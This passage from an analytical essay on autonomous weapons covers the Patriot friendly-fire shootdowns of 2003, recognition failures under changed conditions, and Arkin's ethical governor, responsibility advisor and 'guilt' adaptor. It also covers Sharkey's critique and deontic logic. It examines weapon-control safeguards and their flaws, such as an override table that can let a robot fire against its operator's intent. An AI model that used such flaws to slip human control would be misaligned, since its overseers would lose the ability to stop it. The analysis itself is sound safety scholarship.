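| Fixed post | 0.001 | 0.6% | 7% |
| Roaming robot | 0.05 | 26% | 97% |

A limit on duration lowers *T*, while limits on area and targets are meant to lower *r*. Using more robots adds to the total operating time. A hundred fixed posts that each run for 72 hours add up to 7,200 hours, and the chance that at least one of them meets something unforeseen is above 99.9%. An army that buys many copies of a weapon should therefore expect some unforeseen situations, even if the weapon is very reliable.

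The model does not account for the way real surprises cluster, as when shelling drives a family and its neighbours onto the road, or for an opponent who raises the rate on purpose. It also treats a stray cow and a surrendering platoon as equal, and leaves out how often the robot would do the right thing despite the surprise. Most importantly, nobody knows *r* for a real mission, and estimating it from trials is a separate problem.

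### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system is the best-documented case of a weapon whose rules did not fit its surroundings. A Patriot crew supervises software that classifies whatever the unit's radar tracks. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three airmen.

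The Patriots' role was to stop ballistic missiles, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. They engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and the board counted eight of these engagements as successes and one as a probable success.

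However, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in the same airspace, and the board put the ratio at 4,000 friendly aircraft to each enemy missile. The Patriot system's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but the board called it a "poor match" for the conditions in Iraq. With about 60 Patriot units in the field, the board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected.

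The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), those criteria were very broad because they covered the many missiles available worldwide, not just the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. Both the British inquiry and the American one, which *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) summarises, found that the crew had followed their rules of engagement.

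The Tornado's crew almost certainly did not know that anything was wrong. The Ministry of Defence thought the most likely cause of the missing reply was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The crew could have followed a procedure for flying home without a working identification system, but only if they had known that theirs had failed. The Patriot unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the unit had to reach its headquarters by radio through a neighbouring unit. The Patriot unit also lacked the codes for a second identification signal that all coalition aircraft used.

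*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since that decade. He writes that when Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use the automatic mode, because Patriot worked lower down, in a more crowded and ambiguous sky. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for manual control. The apparent success persuaded the Army to drop the restriction and rely on the automatic mode, but conditions in the next war were different.

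Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had shown Patriot's software misclassifying targets, but that this information never reached the crews' training. The Army also found, in a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything else in the air had atrophied.

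Patriot is imperfect evidence about ground robots because it stayed in its area, people took part in the decisions, and the Tornado's loss required several faults at once. It does show that a weapon with a narrow task can still operate in a very crowded environment, and that the people supervising it may not notice when its rules no longer fit the situation.

### What changed conditions do to recognition

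Patriot classified targets by criteria such as flight profile. A modern robot would more likely use a neural network trained on example images, which raises the question of how well the network works when the robot moves somewhere new.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) tested this with radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models. The network learned from images taken on sandstone and bare soil, then had to identify the same vehicle models in a factory area, a town and woodland. It was right 96.8% of the time on new images from the training scenes, but only 22.8% of the time in the new scenes. Guessing would have scored 2.5%.

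Accuracy fell in the new scenes partly because the network had learned the ground as well as the vehicles. Shaya trained another copy on images with the vehicle blanked out, and it still identified the missing vehicle correctly 75.6% of the time on familiar ground, but only 6.9% of the time in the new scenes. A copy given only the vehicle did better in the new scenes than one given the whole image, but it reached only 30.8%, so the background accounts for a modest part of the loss.

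Accuracy also depended on the viewing angle. With the amount of training data held constant, it averaged 57% when the radar's downward angle was 15 degrees from the nearest training angle, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Shaya then trained the network on images from the test angle for all but a few vehicle models. At the 45-degree gap, accuracy on those few was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when no model had training images from that angle. The network mostly mistook them for models it had been trained on at that angle. Adding images from a new angle for most models can therefore make the network worse at recognizing the rest.

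Shaya's figures come from a single-author preprint and are not error rates for a weapon. Choosing among 40 vehicle models is also much harder than telling a tank from a bus. Other tasks show smaller losses. *SULAND_v2* (Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 configurations of software that looks for landmines lying on the surface in ordinary colour photographs. The best configuration scored 0.908, where 1 is perfect, on images from Italy like those used in training. On images from the United States, the best score was 0.799. Different models achieved the two scores, so the gap doesn't measure how much any one detector's performance dropped. The best model on the American images found only 67.5% of the mines.

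Lekhak and colleagues also found that a labeling error caused some of the apparent failure in earlier tests. Someone had swapped the labels of the two mine types in the American images, and correcting this raised the average score of one family of detectors by about 25 percentage points. Reports of collapse under new conditions therefore deserve some suspicion, but accuracy does consistently fall. Lekhak and colleagues cite an earlier study by Baur and colleagues in which it fell from 99.3% on partly familiar test images to 71.5% on completely new ones.

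### Can the robot notice that it is outside its limits?

Poor recognition would be less dangerous if the robot could detect when it was unreliable. Researchers have built many detectors that score how much an image differs from the training data. A common measure of a detector's quality is the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar image a higher score than a random familiar one. This probability is 100% for a perfect detector and 50% for random guessing.

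Most tests use clear images. In *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) also tested the detectors on images with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and bad weather, at the highest severity. They corrupted familiar and unfamiliar images alike, as fog would. These are some of their results for a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images.

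| What the detector relies on | Clear images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| The network's own confidence (MSP) | 86.9% | 72.8% |
| Similarity to the nearest training images (KNN) | 75.9% | 37.8% |
| Distance from the training classes (RMDS) | 91.0% | 50.7% |
| Running averages that follow the changing conditions (DART) | 96.1% | 89.1% |

RMDS was the best of the older methods on clear images but no better than chance on corrupted ones. A detector that scores below 50% does worse than chance, and tends to rank familiar objects in fog as stranger than unfamiliar objects in fog. The detectors that did worst compare each image with stored information about the training data, which is no longer a good reference when everything looks different.

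DART, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, held up much better. It processes images in batches and keeps one running average for those that seem familiar and another for those that do not. It updates both as conditions change and scores each new image by which average it is closer to. This progress counts against the view that such detectors must fail in bad conditions. But the main tests favoured DART, because half of every batch was unfamiliar. Lee and colleagues report that DART stays reliable when only 1% of the images are unfamiliar, if its early estimates are stable. When they mixed all five sources of unfamiliar images, its score fell to 68.1%. A guard robot might see nothing unusual for a week and then meet three people on a bridge, which would give DART little unfamiliar data to average.

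A separate test in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Here only the familiar objects changed in appearance, and the detector had to avoid mistaking them for unfamiliar ones. Earlier methods scored between about 50% and 69%, and the best version of the paper's method reached 80.1%.

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) argues that a change in appearance can leave the recognition task without a proper answer. This is an objection to some researchers' preference for software that keeps working when appearances change and raises an alarm only for new kinds of object. On a battlefield, for example, smoke might hide a man's hands, and the software should then raise an alarm because no amount of training can recover what the camera did not see.

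The software's estimates of its own performance are not dependable. For radar detectors, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that estimates based on a detector's average confidence tend to be too high once conditions have changed. An armed robot also needs to detect such changes before it fires. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026), which uses a search-and-rescue drone as its example, argues that evaluations should measure how long a tool takes to detect a change as well as how accurately it does so.

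Even a perfect detector of strange images would miss some of the failures in the bridge case. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) includes changes of context among the shifts an autonomous system can meet, such as when a car has to take a tunnel because its planned bridge is closed. If the declaration about civilians expired an hour ago, the image of the man with the rifle would not show it.

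### Tightening and renewing the limits

Defenders of narrow missions can reply that these limits were badly chosen, and that commanders can tighten a limit or renew it before it becomes outdated. The Tornado inquiry partly supports them. It concluded that the missile criteria should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq, which might well have saved the aircraft.

Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered Patriot units to keep their launchers on standby, so that the system could not fire until someone had taken a second look. The F/A-18 was still lost under this tighter rule. By his account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the units under him were in automatic mode, so the first available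 launcher fired. With no real missile to find, the interceptor detected the F/A-18 and hit it.

US Central Command gave a simpler explanation. It concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile, according to the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Hawley's 2007 report also describes a misclassified aircraft, so the claim of a false track comes from his later account. In either version, the extra step did not prevent the mistake.

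The Air Force then forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Patriots shot down no more friendly aircraft in that war, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission. Hawley judged that the order took Patriot out of the fight, and that it was lucky Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot defended.

Tightening the limits works best where the remaining task is still worth doing. A ship's gun that fires only at fast incoming missiles loses little if its operators narrow the range of speeds and directions. A robot that attacks armoured vehicles on an open road for an hour while a drone watches the approaches also loses little under tighter limits. The commander can see whether civilians are coming, and the type of target is unlikely to change in that time. A fixed post behind a fence can also run under strict limits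 for months, provided that soldiers control the fence.

At the invented rate of 0.05 surprises an hour, a roaming robot has a 7% chance of meeting something unforeseen in about 86 minutes, the same as the fixed post has in 72 hours. Even if a commander renews the robot's orders every 86 minutes, the chance of at least one surprise over the 50 such periods in 72 hours is still 97%. Renewal helps only if the person who renews the order has fresh information and uses it, for instance by calling the robot back when refugees appear on the road.

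The reply requires fresh information, which weakens the case for a mobile robot. Commanders want to send robots into buildings first because they do not know who is inside. If soldiers must search the building before the robot may enter, they have already taken the risk that it was supposed to spare them. A robot behind enemy lines with a jammed radio cannot receive a renewed order. If its orders lapse after an hour, it is of little use for a longer mission, but if they don't, it acts on old assumptions. With a reliable link, a person could look at each target through the robot's camera, so the army would have less need for a robot that selects its own targets.

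## Can the laws of war be written as constraints that a robot checks before it fires?

A robot that cannot receive new limits because its radio is jammed can still check a stored version of the law before each shot. In the late 2000s, Arkin's laboratory designed software to do this, with funding from the US Army. Its central part, the ethical governor, checks each proposed use of force against a list of constraints and permits or blocks it. Arkin named it after the governor on James Watt's steam engine, which kept the machine within set bounds.

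The governor sits between the robot's control software and its weapons. When another part of the software proposes an action, such as releasing a bomb, the governor can stop or change it. It does not look for targets or choose goals. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner describe it in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* as largely a "bolt-on component", so engineers could in principle add it to an existing robot.

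The full design has three more parts, according to the abstract quoted in FoAM's *robot ethics*. One builds ethical limits into the robot's behaviours from the start, so that they propose fewer unlawful actions. The ethical adaptor changes the robot's behaviour after it has done harm, and the responsibility advisor tells operators what they are responsible for.

### The formal rule and the constraints

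Let *P* be the set of all responses the robot could make, and let ρ (the Greek letter rho) be one of them. The label *i* marks the situation and *j* marks a particular lethal response, so ρ(lethal-ij) is lethal response *j* in situation *i*. P(l-unethical) is the set of lethal responses that the rules forbid. Every response the robot carries out must satisfy

ρ ∉ P(l-unethical)

where ∉ means "is not a member of". If the control software proposes a forbidden response, the governor replaces it with ø, the null response, or with an acceptable alternative.

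This formula states the goal but not how to decide whether a particular shot belongs to the forbidden set. A set of constraints, *C*, determines that. C(Forbidden) contains prohibitions from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. C(Obligate) contains obligations from the rules of engagement alone, which state what the mission requires the robot to attack, for example "Enemy convoys must be engaged".

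Each constraint is a record with seven fields. This one protects cultural property:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Text explaining that nobody may attack cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Classification | The class of rule, which the software uses for sorting |
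| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark |

"Discriminated" means the software has identified the target with enough confidence. The descriptions are for human readers, and the governor evaluates only the logical form.

In this example, the description forbids attacks on cultural property, but the logical form forbids attacks on anything near it. The treaties give no distance, so someone also has to decide how near is too near. Writing even a rule this simple as code therefore involves legal decisions.

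The robot keeps the laws of war in long-term memory and the rules for the current mission in short-term memory. Changing the long-term constraints requires permission from two people.

### From sensor readings to permission

The governor works only if other software has already classified what the sensors detect. That software gives each candidate target a class *p*, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty λ (lambda). Before the mission, someone sets a minimum certainty τ (tau) for each class. If λ is below τ, the robot is not allowed to attack, but it can move to get a better view.

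The governor then turns this information, together with maps and mission orders, into true-or-false statements such as "Target Within Killzone" or "Target Is a Muster" (a gathering of soldiers). It recomputes them each time the control software proposes an action, and applies these checks:

1. Someone has authorised lethal force and accepted responsibility for it, and there is a military need for the attack.
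2. The software has identified the target with enough certainty.
3. Every active prohibition is false.
4. At least one active obligation is true.
5. Some combination of weapon and aim keeps the expected harm to civilians acceptable.

In symbols, the robot may fire only if

A ∧ D ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ … ∨ fₘ) ∧ (o₁ ∨ … ∨ oₙ) ∧ Q

Here *A* is the authorisation in step 1, *D* is the identification, f₁ to fₘ are the prohibitions, o₁ to oₙ are the obligations, and *Q* is the result of step 5. The signs ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not".

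The fourth check is stricter than the law, which lets a soldier attack a lawful target without an order to attack that kind of target. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan require an obligation so that the operator knows beforehand exactly what the robot may use force for.

It also gives some protection in novel situations. If the robot meets something its orders do not mention, no obligation is true and it holds fire. But a missing prohibition can allow it to fire. Suppose the orders oblige the robot to attack armed people near a bridge, and nobody has written a prohibition for armed people who are surrendering. Every prohibition is then false and the robot may fire. The governor's safety in unforeseen situations therefore depends heavily on how narrowly the commander words the obligations.

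When a check fails, the governor blocks the weapon and the robot resumes its mission. The governor also reports the violated constraint to the planning software and the operator so they can look for another approach, such as waiting until a convoy has passed a hospital. If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the procedure is to reclassify the person as a noncombatant and request that friendly forces take them prisoner.

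### Choosing a weapon

For the fifth check, the governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It tries every release position that would work, discards those that violate a prohibition, and keeps the one with the lowest expected total of casualties and damage to buildings. If this total is too high for the target's importance, the governor tries a less effective weapon. If no weapon passes, the robot does not fire.

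Arkin's group based this search on the philosopher Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which requires an attacker to actively try to reduce civilian harm as well as not intend it. The prototype uses a table to determine how much civilian harm is acceptable. The table ranks targets from 1 to 5 by military importance and allows no harm for level 1, low harm for level 2, medium for levels 3 and 4, and high for level 5. The group invented these values for the demonstration.

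Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a leading critic of autonomous weapons, thinks this leaves out the main difficulty. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he distinguishes the easy proportionality problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do the least harm from the hard one of deciding whether the military gain justifies the attack at all. In his example, software might find a bomb that kills 50 children at a school instead of 200, without anyone having established that the attack should go ahead.

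The governor does a little more than solve the easy problem, because it can block an attack outright. But it decides whether to block one by looking up values in a table that people filled in beforehand. The person who ranks a target at 5 rather than 2 makes most of the proportionality judgement, possibly before knowing who will be near the target.

### The simulated flights

Arkin's group tested the governor in MissionLab, a robot simulation program. In the demonstrations, an uncrewed aircraft patrolled a set route and could attack only inside designated kill zones. The control software was set to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to block.

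One demonstration was loosely based on a 2006 incident in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The aircraft found enemy fighters at a funeral inside a kill zone, but the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack and reported which constraint prohibited it.

In another, a convoy stood near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a parked taxi. No prohibition ruled out the attack in advance, and the order to engage convoys was active. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged either building and found one that would damage neither. It then permitted a 500-pound bomb, although the blast might have killed the people in the taxi.

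A smaller weapon on the aircraft, a Hellfire missile, might have spared the noncombatants. In the prototype's invented figures, the bomb endangered noncombatants within 2,000 feet and had a 90% chance of destroying a small convoy. The missile endangered them within 20 feet but had a 20% chance of success. The search never evaluated the missile because it stops at the first weapon whose expected harm is tolerable. It minimises civilian harm for a given weapon, but not across all the weapons on board.

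The simulation gave the aircraft the information that is difficult to obtain: which people and vehicles were hostile, where the protected buildings stood, how important the targets were and what each weapon would do. The demonstrations therefore show that the program applies its rules to correct inputs, which is necessary but the easier part of the task. They do not show what happens if the aircraft mistakes a line of farm trucks for a hostile convoy.

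The governor's success in the funeral case is also less impressive than it seems, because it blocked the attack based on where the fighters were standing. It could not recognize a burial, so the cultural constraint would not have applied if they had buried their comrades in an open field.

### What happens at the bridge

At the bridge, the most important facts concern people's condition and intentions, not their location. Suppose the orders include an obligation to engage armed people who approach. To decide about the man with the rifle, the governor would need information like this:

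| Statement | Source | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The target is inside the permitted area | Position and map | True |
| The target is near a hospital or cultural landmark | Map | False |
| The target is armed | Recognition software | True |
| The target is a combatant | Recognition software and intelligence reports | Uncertain |
| The target is wounded | Recognition software, which the design does not supply | Probably false for him, true for the man he supports |
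| The target is surrendering | Recognition software, which the design does not supply | Unknown |

The map rules out the location-based prohibitions, and the rifle satisfies the obligation. If the recognition software classifies him as a combatant with enough confidence, the decision depends on the last row. A programmer can easily write a prohibition with the logical form "TargetDiscriminated AND TargetIsSurrendering", but the governor cannot determine whether the second condition is true. If the recognition software produces no output about surrender, the governor presumably treats that condition as false, and the robot may shoot a man who is trying to give himself up.

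An obvious fix is to add a third value, "unknown", and block the shot whenever a prohibition might apply. This would save the man at the bridge, but it would also protect almost any fighter seen from a distance, because the robot can rarely rule out that he intends to surrender.

Even if the robot could detect a waving shirt perfectly, it would still have to determine whether it may attack the other two people. The prototype used propositional logic, in which each statement is either true or false and no variables stand for individuals. A richer logic could express the rule "if *x* is surrendering and *y* is with *x*, do not attack *y*". Someone would still have to decide whether this is a good rule, and the law is unclear about when one man can surrender for three.

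The wounded man raises the same difficulty. The governor can forbid attacks on him and count him as a possible noncombatant casualty of a shot at his helper, but only if the software recognises that he is wounded. He gets neither protection if it just detects two upright men.

### The responsibility advisor

The responsibility advisor works mostly before the mission. The operator logs in with his name, military identification number and date of training, and the software checks that he is authorized to conduct the mission. He chooses from missions that a commander has approved. The software then shows him each obligation in plain language, with relevant news stories and laws, and he ticks a box to accept it. Next, it shows him any prohibitions that have changed since his training. Finally, he types his name to accept responsibility.

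This addresses a weakness of the governor. A broadly worded obligation can lead to a wrongful attack, so it helps if a person has to read it. It is less clear whether operators would still read it carefully after seeing it many times. In the one reported feasibility test, an experimenter acted as a new user and confirmed that the program displayed the right rules for two missions. One was the funeral, and the other came from video of an American helicopter crew who shot three men planting a bomb and were then told to kill the one who was wounded. Arkin and colleagues planned further experiments to test whether the advice makes people follow the law more closely, but they give no results.

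The advisor also handles overrides. To make the robot fire against the governor's decision, two authorised people must send separate coded messages. The advisor shows them the constraints they are about to violate and reports the override to higher authorities. A single operator can immediately stop the robot from firing, without giving a reason. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to leave out the override that permits firing, so that the system "can only err on the side of not firing".

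They combine the governor's setting and the operator's override with a logical operation called exclusive or:

| Governor's decision | Operator overrides? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | No | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | Yes | Can fire |
| Fire | No | Can fire |
| Fire | Yes | Cannot fire |

The paper does not discuss one risk of this arrangement. The override reverses the governor's decision, whatever it is. Suppose an operator uses it to stop an attack, and a moment later the governor detects a reason not to fire. If the override is still on, the situation moves from the last row of the table to the second, and the robot can fire although the operator tried to stop it and the governor's decision was not to fire. The rule requiring two people would prevent this if the software applied it again after every change, but a separate stop command that always takes priority would be simpler.

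### The ethical adaptor and its "guilt"

The ethical adaptor deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. After each attack, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors and reports by people nearby, and compares it with what it predicted before firing. For damage of type *i*, let dᵢ be the actual amount, d̂ᵢ the predicted amount and tᵢ the tolerance. If

dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

the adaptor increases a number called guilt. Operators can also raise it by criticising what the robot did. The number cannot fall during a mission unless an operator overrides the adaptor. As it rises, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first. At the maximum it switches off all of them, and the robot can then do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance until people have reviewed its conduct.

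The amount added comes from a psychological model of how likely people are to feel guilty. In slightly simplified notation,

Guilt = a(β − θ), with β = σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + σ₄n₄ + u

The four *n* values measure friendly casualties, noncombatant casualties, noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's importance allowed, and excess damage to civilian buildings. Each σ (sigma) is the weight for one of these harms, *u* is an amount from operator input, and θ (theta) is a threshold set for the robot before the mission. The factor *a* is 1 for a mission of low importance, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high, so the same harm produces less guilt on a more important mission.

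In a simulated patrol, an uncrewed helicopter bombed a target after predicting no civilian harm. Ground forces then found two dead noncombatants, and the robot saw that it had badly damaged a civilian building. The four weights were infinity, 1, 50 and 25, and the calculation left out θ and *u*:

0.75 × [0 + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

A value of 57.75 out of a possible 100 was enough to disable the robot's bombs. It then attacked its next target with Hellfire missiles, killed more noncombatants than predicted, and lost the use of all its weapons.

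The two deaths by themselves contributed only 1.5 points, while exceeding what the target justified added 37.5 and the damaged building added 18.75. Arkin and colleagues call the weights arbitrary placeholders, so the ratio between a life and a building should not be taken as their moral view. But the formula's structure makes the adaptor respond mainly to unexpected or excessive harm.

That feature is sensible for novel situations. When a robot's predictions keep failing, something about the place probably differs from what its designers assumed, and the robot should have less freedom to use force there. But the adaptor reacts only after people have died and someone has noticed the deaths. The designers also meant the robot to help turn its mistakes into new prohibitions after a mission, but they had not built that part.

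Sharkey objects to the word "guilt". He compares the adaptor to a thermostat, which cuts the heating at a set temperature, and *Wishful Mnemonics* suggests "weapons disabler" as a more neutral name. Arkin and colleagues say in a footnote that "guilt" refers to a variable and that the robot does not experience guilt as a human might. The two sides therefore agree about what the software does, but Sharkey worries that politicians and officers will not read the footnote and will believe that a robot with "guilt" can reason about right and wrong.

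### Sharkey's objection and Arkin's reply

Sharkey's main objection is that the governor is a "back-end system" that depends on information from other systems nobody has yet built. It cannot itself tell a baby from a wounded soldier. He also argues that it has no method for interpreting the laws of war in a particular context, or for resolving conflicts between laws in novel situations.

The point about perception is correct, and Arkin's group concedes it. *Moral Decision-making* explicitly assumes that robots will be able to identify targets accurately, and acknowledges that this was beyond the state of the art in most situations.

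The governor's prohibitions always override its obligations, so "protect hospitals" overrides "engage convoys" when the two conflict. Two prohibitions cannot conflict, because a robot can obey both by doing nothing. Sharkey also writes that the system has no inference engine, but the prototype included a simple program that evaluated logical formulas.

The governor avoids these conflicts by leaving out duties to act. If enemy soldiers beside a mosque were about to shoot prisoners, the robot would satisfy every constraint by holding fire, and the prisoners would die. A commander might think it right to shoot, but the governor cannot weigh that option against holding fire. So Sharkey is right that it cannot resolve hard conflicts, although it always produces an answer.

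Sharkey's point about interpretation is stronger. In *Killing Made Easy*, he describes Arkin's constraints as a set of complex if-then statements and asks how a robot would tell a bus full of schoolchildren from a bus full of guards. He also mentions children forced to carry empty rifles. Adding a rule for each such case does not help much, because the number of possible cases may, he thinks, be infinite. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) similarly objects that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of the person's intentions, which a list of legal rules does not provide.

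Arkin replies with his usual standard, that a robot need only do better than human soldiers. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he expects that robots will eventually have better sensors than soldiers and combine information from more sources. He also thinks they can avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore evidence that contradicts their expectations. He cites it as a likely factor in the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

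As evidence of how human troops behave, he relies heavily on a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the Surgeon General's Office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines thought that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect. Although they reported having had ethics training, 28% of soldiers and 31% of marines had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond.

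These figures support Arkin's claim that the human standard is low, but they do not show that a robot would meet it. The survey mostly measures anger, attitudes and deliberate misconduct, while a robot's worst failures would probably come from misunderstanding what it sees. A robot that never abuses prisoners could still kill more civilians than a platoon of angry soldiers. Determining which is better would require comparing how often each attacks the wrong people in similar conditions, and the governor's demonstrations do not provide those rates.

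Arkin himself says it is too early to tell whether the project will succeed. The "daunting problems" he lists include turning treaties into rules a machine can use and building software that distinguishes combatants from noncombatants better than existing methods. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether such problems will be solved. Arkin expects engineers to solve them, while Sharkey suspects that human-level discrimination may be impossible to compute and would spend the money on training and supervising soldiers.

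Sharkey and Arkin agree in part. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey says the real value of Arkin's work would be to add safety constraints that reduce civilian casualties. That fits the evidence from the simulations well. Software can stop a weapon from firing near a mapped hospital without inferring anyone's intentions, and this check could also help when a person is in control. Arkin and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which an operator who tries to fire in violation of a constraint sees a warning and must pull the trigger a second time.

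### What deontic logic adds

The governor uses ordinary logic, which describes what is true. It records the moral part separately, by labelling a formula as a prohibition or an obligation. Deontic logic puts these ideas into the formulas themselves. It writes O(*p*) for "*p* is obligatory", and defines the rest from that:

- *p* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: F(*p*) = O(¬*p*).
- *p* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: P(*p*) = ¬O(¬*p*).

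A program can then reason about duties as well as facts. For example, before a mission begins, it can check whether a commander's new order contradicts an existing one. It can also try to represent duties that arise only after someone has broken another duty. A robot ought not to wound a civilian, but if it does, it ought to call for a medic. The governor evaluates only proposals to use force, so the duty to call for a medic does not fit naturally into it.

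Arkin and colleagues considered deontic logic and decided they did not need it, because the laws of war and the rules of engagement are relatively clear about what they require and forbid. They thought deontic logic was better suited to fields such as healthcare. In an interview with Robohub, Arkin credited Selmer Bringsjord, a logician at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, with applying it to robot ethics.

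Bringsjord and his colleague Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu later used a logic of this kind to formalise the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harmful side effects but forbids using harm as a means. Their logic can represent what an agent believes and intends, so it can distinguish bombing a depot despite the harm to people next door from bombing those people to frighten the depot's guards. The governor cannot make this distinction if both attacks cause the same damage. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and colleagues instead used formal verification, which systematically checks a program's possible behaviours, to show that a simulated agent would choose the available plan it ranked least unethical.

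These improve on the governor's logic, but they don't solve its problem with perception. A proof that the agent chooses correctly assumes that the agent's beliefs are correct. At the bridge, a better logic could state more exactly what follows if the man is surrendering, but it could not establish that he is. Standard deontic logic also treats "you must do *p*" and "you must not do *p*" as a contradiction, so designers need to add a way to rank conflicting duties.

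### From the prototype to the field

According to Communications of the ACM, the governor began as part of a research project that Arkin proposed to the US Army Research Office in 2006. He received $300,000 over three years to survey opinion, design the system and build a proof of concept. The magazine reported that it was unclear when, if ever, the Defense Department intended to use the governor.

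No fielded weapon is publicly known to use a governor of this kind, but this is weak evidence that none does, because armies rarely publish the software that controls their weapons. Warships have long had a much simpler version of the idea, a device that stops a gun from firing when it points at the ship's own structure. The device enforces a single prohibition, and its only input is the gun's angle.

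## What would a general ethical decision architecture contain?

A device that stops a ship's gun from hitting its own ship deals with one problem its designers knew about, but a mobile combat robot may meet problems for which nobody wrote a constraint. Lin and colleagues expected such robots to need functional morality, the ability to detect moral considerations and respond to them.

Lin and colleagues argued for functional morality because robots were becoming more autonomous, designers could not anticipate everything that would influence them, and engineers could not predict how their software would respond to new inputs. Unanticipated influences are the strongest reason, because they can affect even a robot with simple software that engineers fully understand. Unpredictable software is partly a reason against functional morality, since software that reasons about ethics adds complexity.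 Growing autonomy is partly a choice, and an army that doesn't want robots to make unreviewed decisions can keep a person in charge of them. Lin and colleagues still preferred robots with limited moral abilities to "ethically blind" ones, because they presumed that armies would develop autonomous weapons anyway.

A robot's software architecture sets out which parts the software has, what each part works out, and which part determines the final decision. Ethical architectures differ in where the ethics comes from. In a top-down design, people choose an ethical theory or a set of rules, and programmers work out how software can apply it. In a bottom-up design, the software learns from examples or from rewards for good conduct. A hybrid design combines the two.

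### Rules that run out or collide

Duty-based ethics, or deontology, judges an act by whether it follows the right rules. A robot using this approach handles a new case by checking which of its rules apply. Arkin's ethical governor largely works this way.

Sometimes no rule applies. Lin and colleagues point out that soldiers face this too, and that the more complicated a situation becomes, the more their orders leave to their own judgement. A robot then has only the default its programmers chose. The programmers can add an exception for each new case, but *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer et al., 2020) warns that a rule with every exception written into it becomes extremely long. A rule can also apply to a case it wasn't meant for. For example, a robot that must protect people from injury might see a surgeon holding a knife over a fallen soldier and stop the operation.

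The First Law in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, one of the best-known rules for robots, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. A combat robot could not obey this law, but one of its loopholes also matters for combat robots. Lin and colleagues describe a criminal who has one robot place dynamite, another attach the cord and a third light it. No robot can tell from its own task that someone will die. Armies divide work similarly when one machine finds a target and another attacks it, so a rule that each machine checks separately may not prevent harm the machines cause together.

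Rules can also conflict. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing*, imagine a care robot whose patient wakes in severe pain and asks for medication. The robot has a duty to keep the patient's pain low, but it must not give medication without a supervisor's permission, and the wireless connection is down. In deontic logic, where O(*A*) means "*A* is obligatory", a moral dilemma consists of three statements:

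O(A), O(B), ¬◇(A ∧ B)

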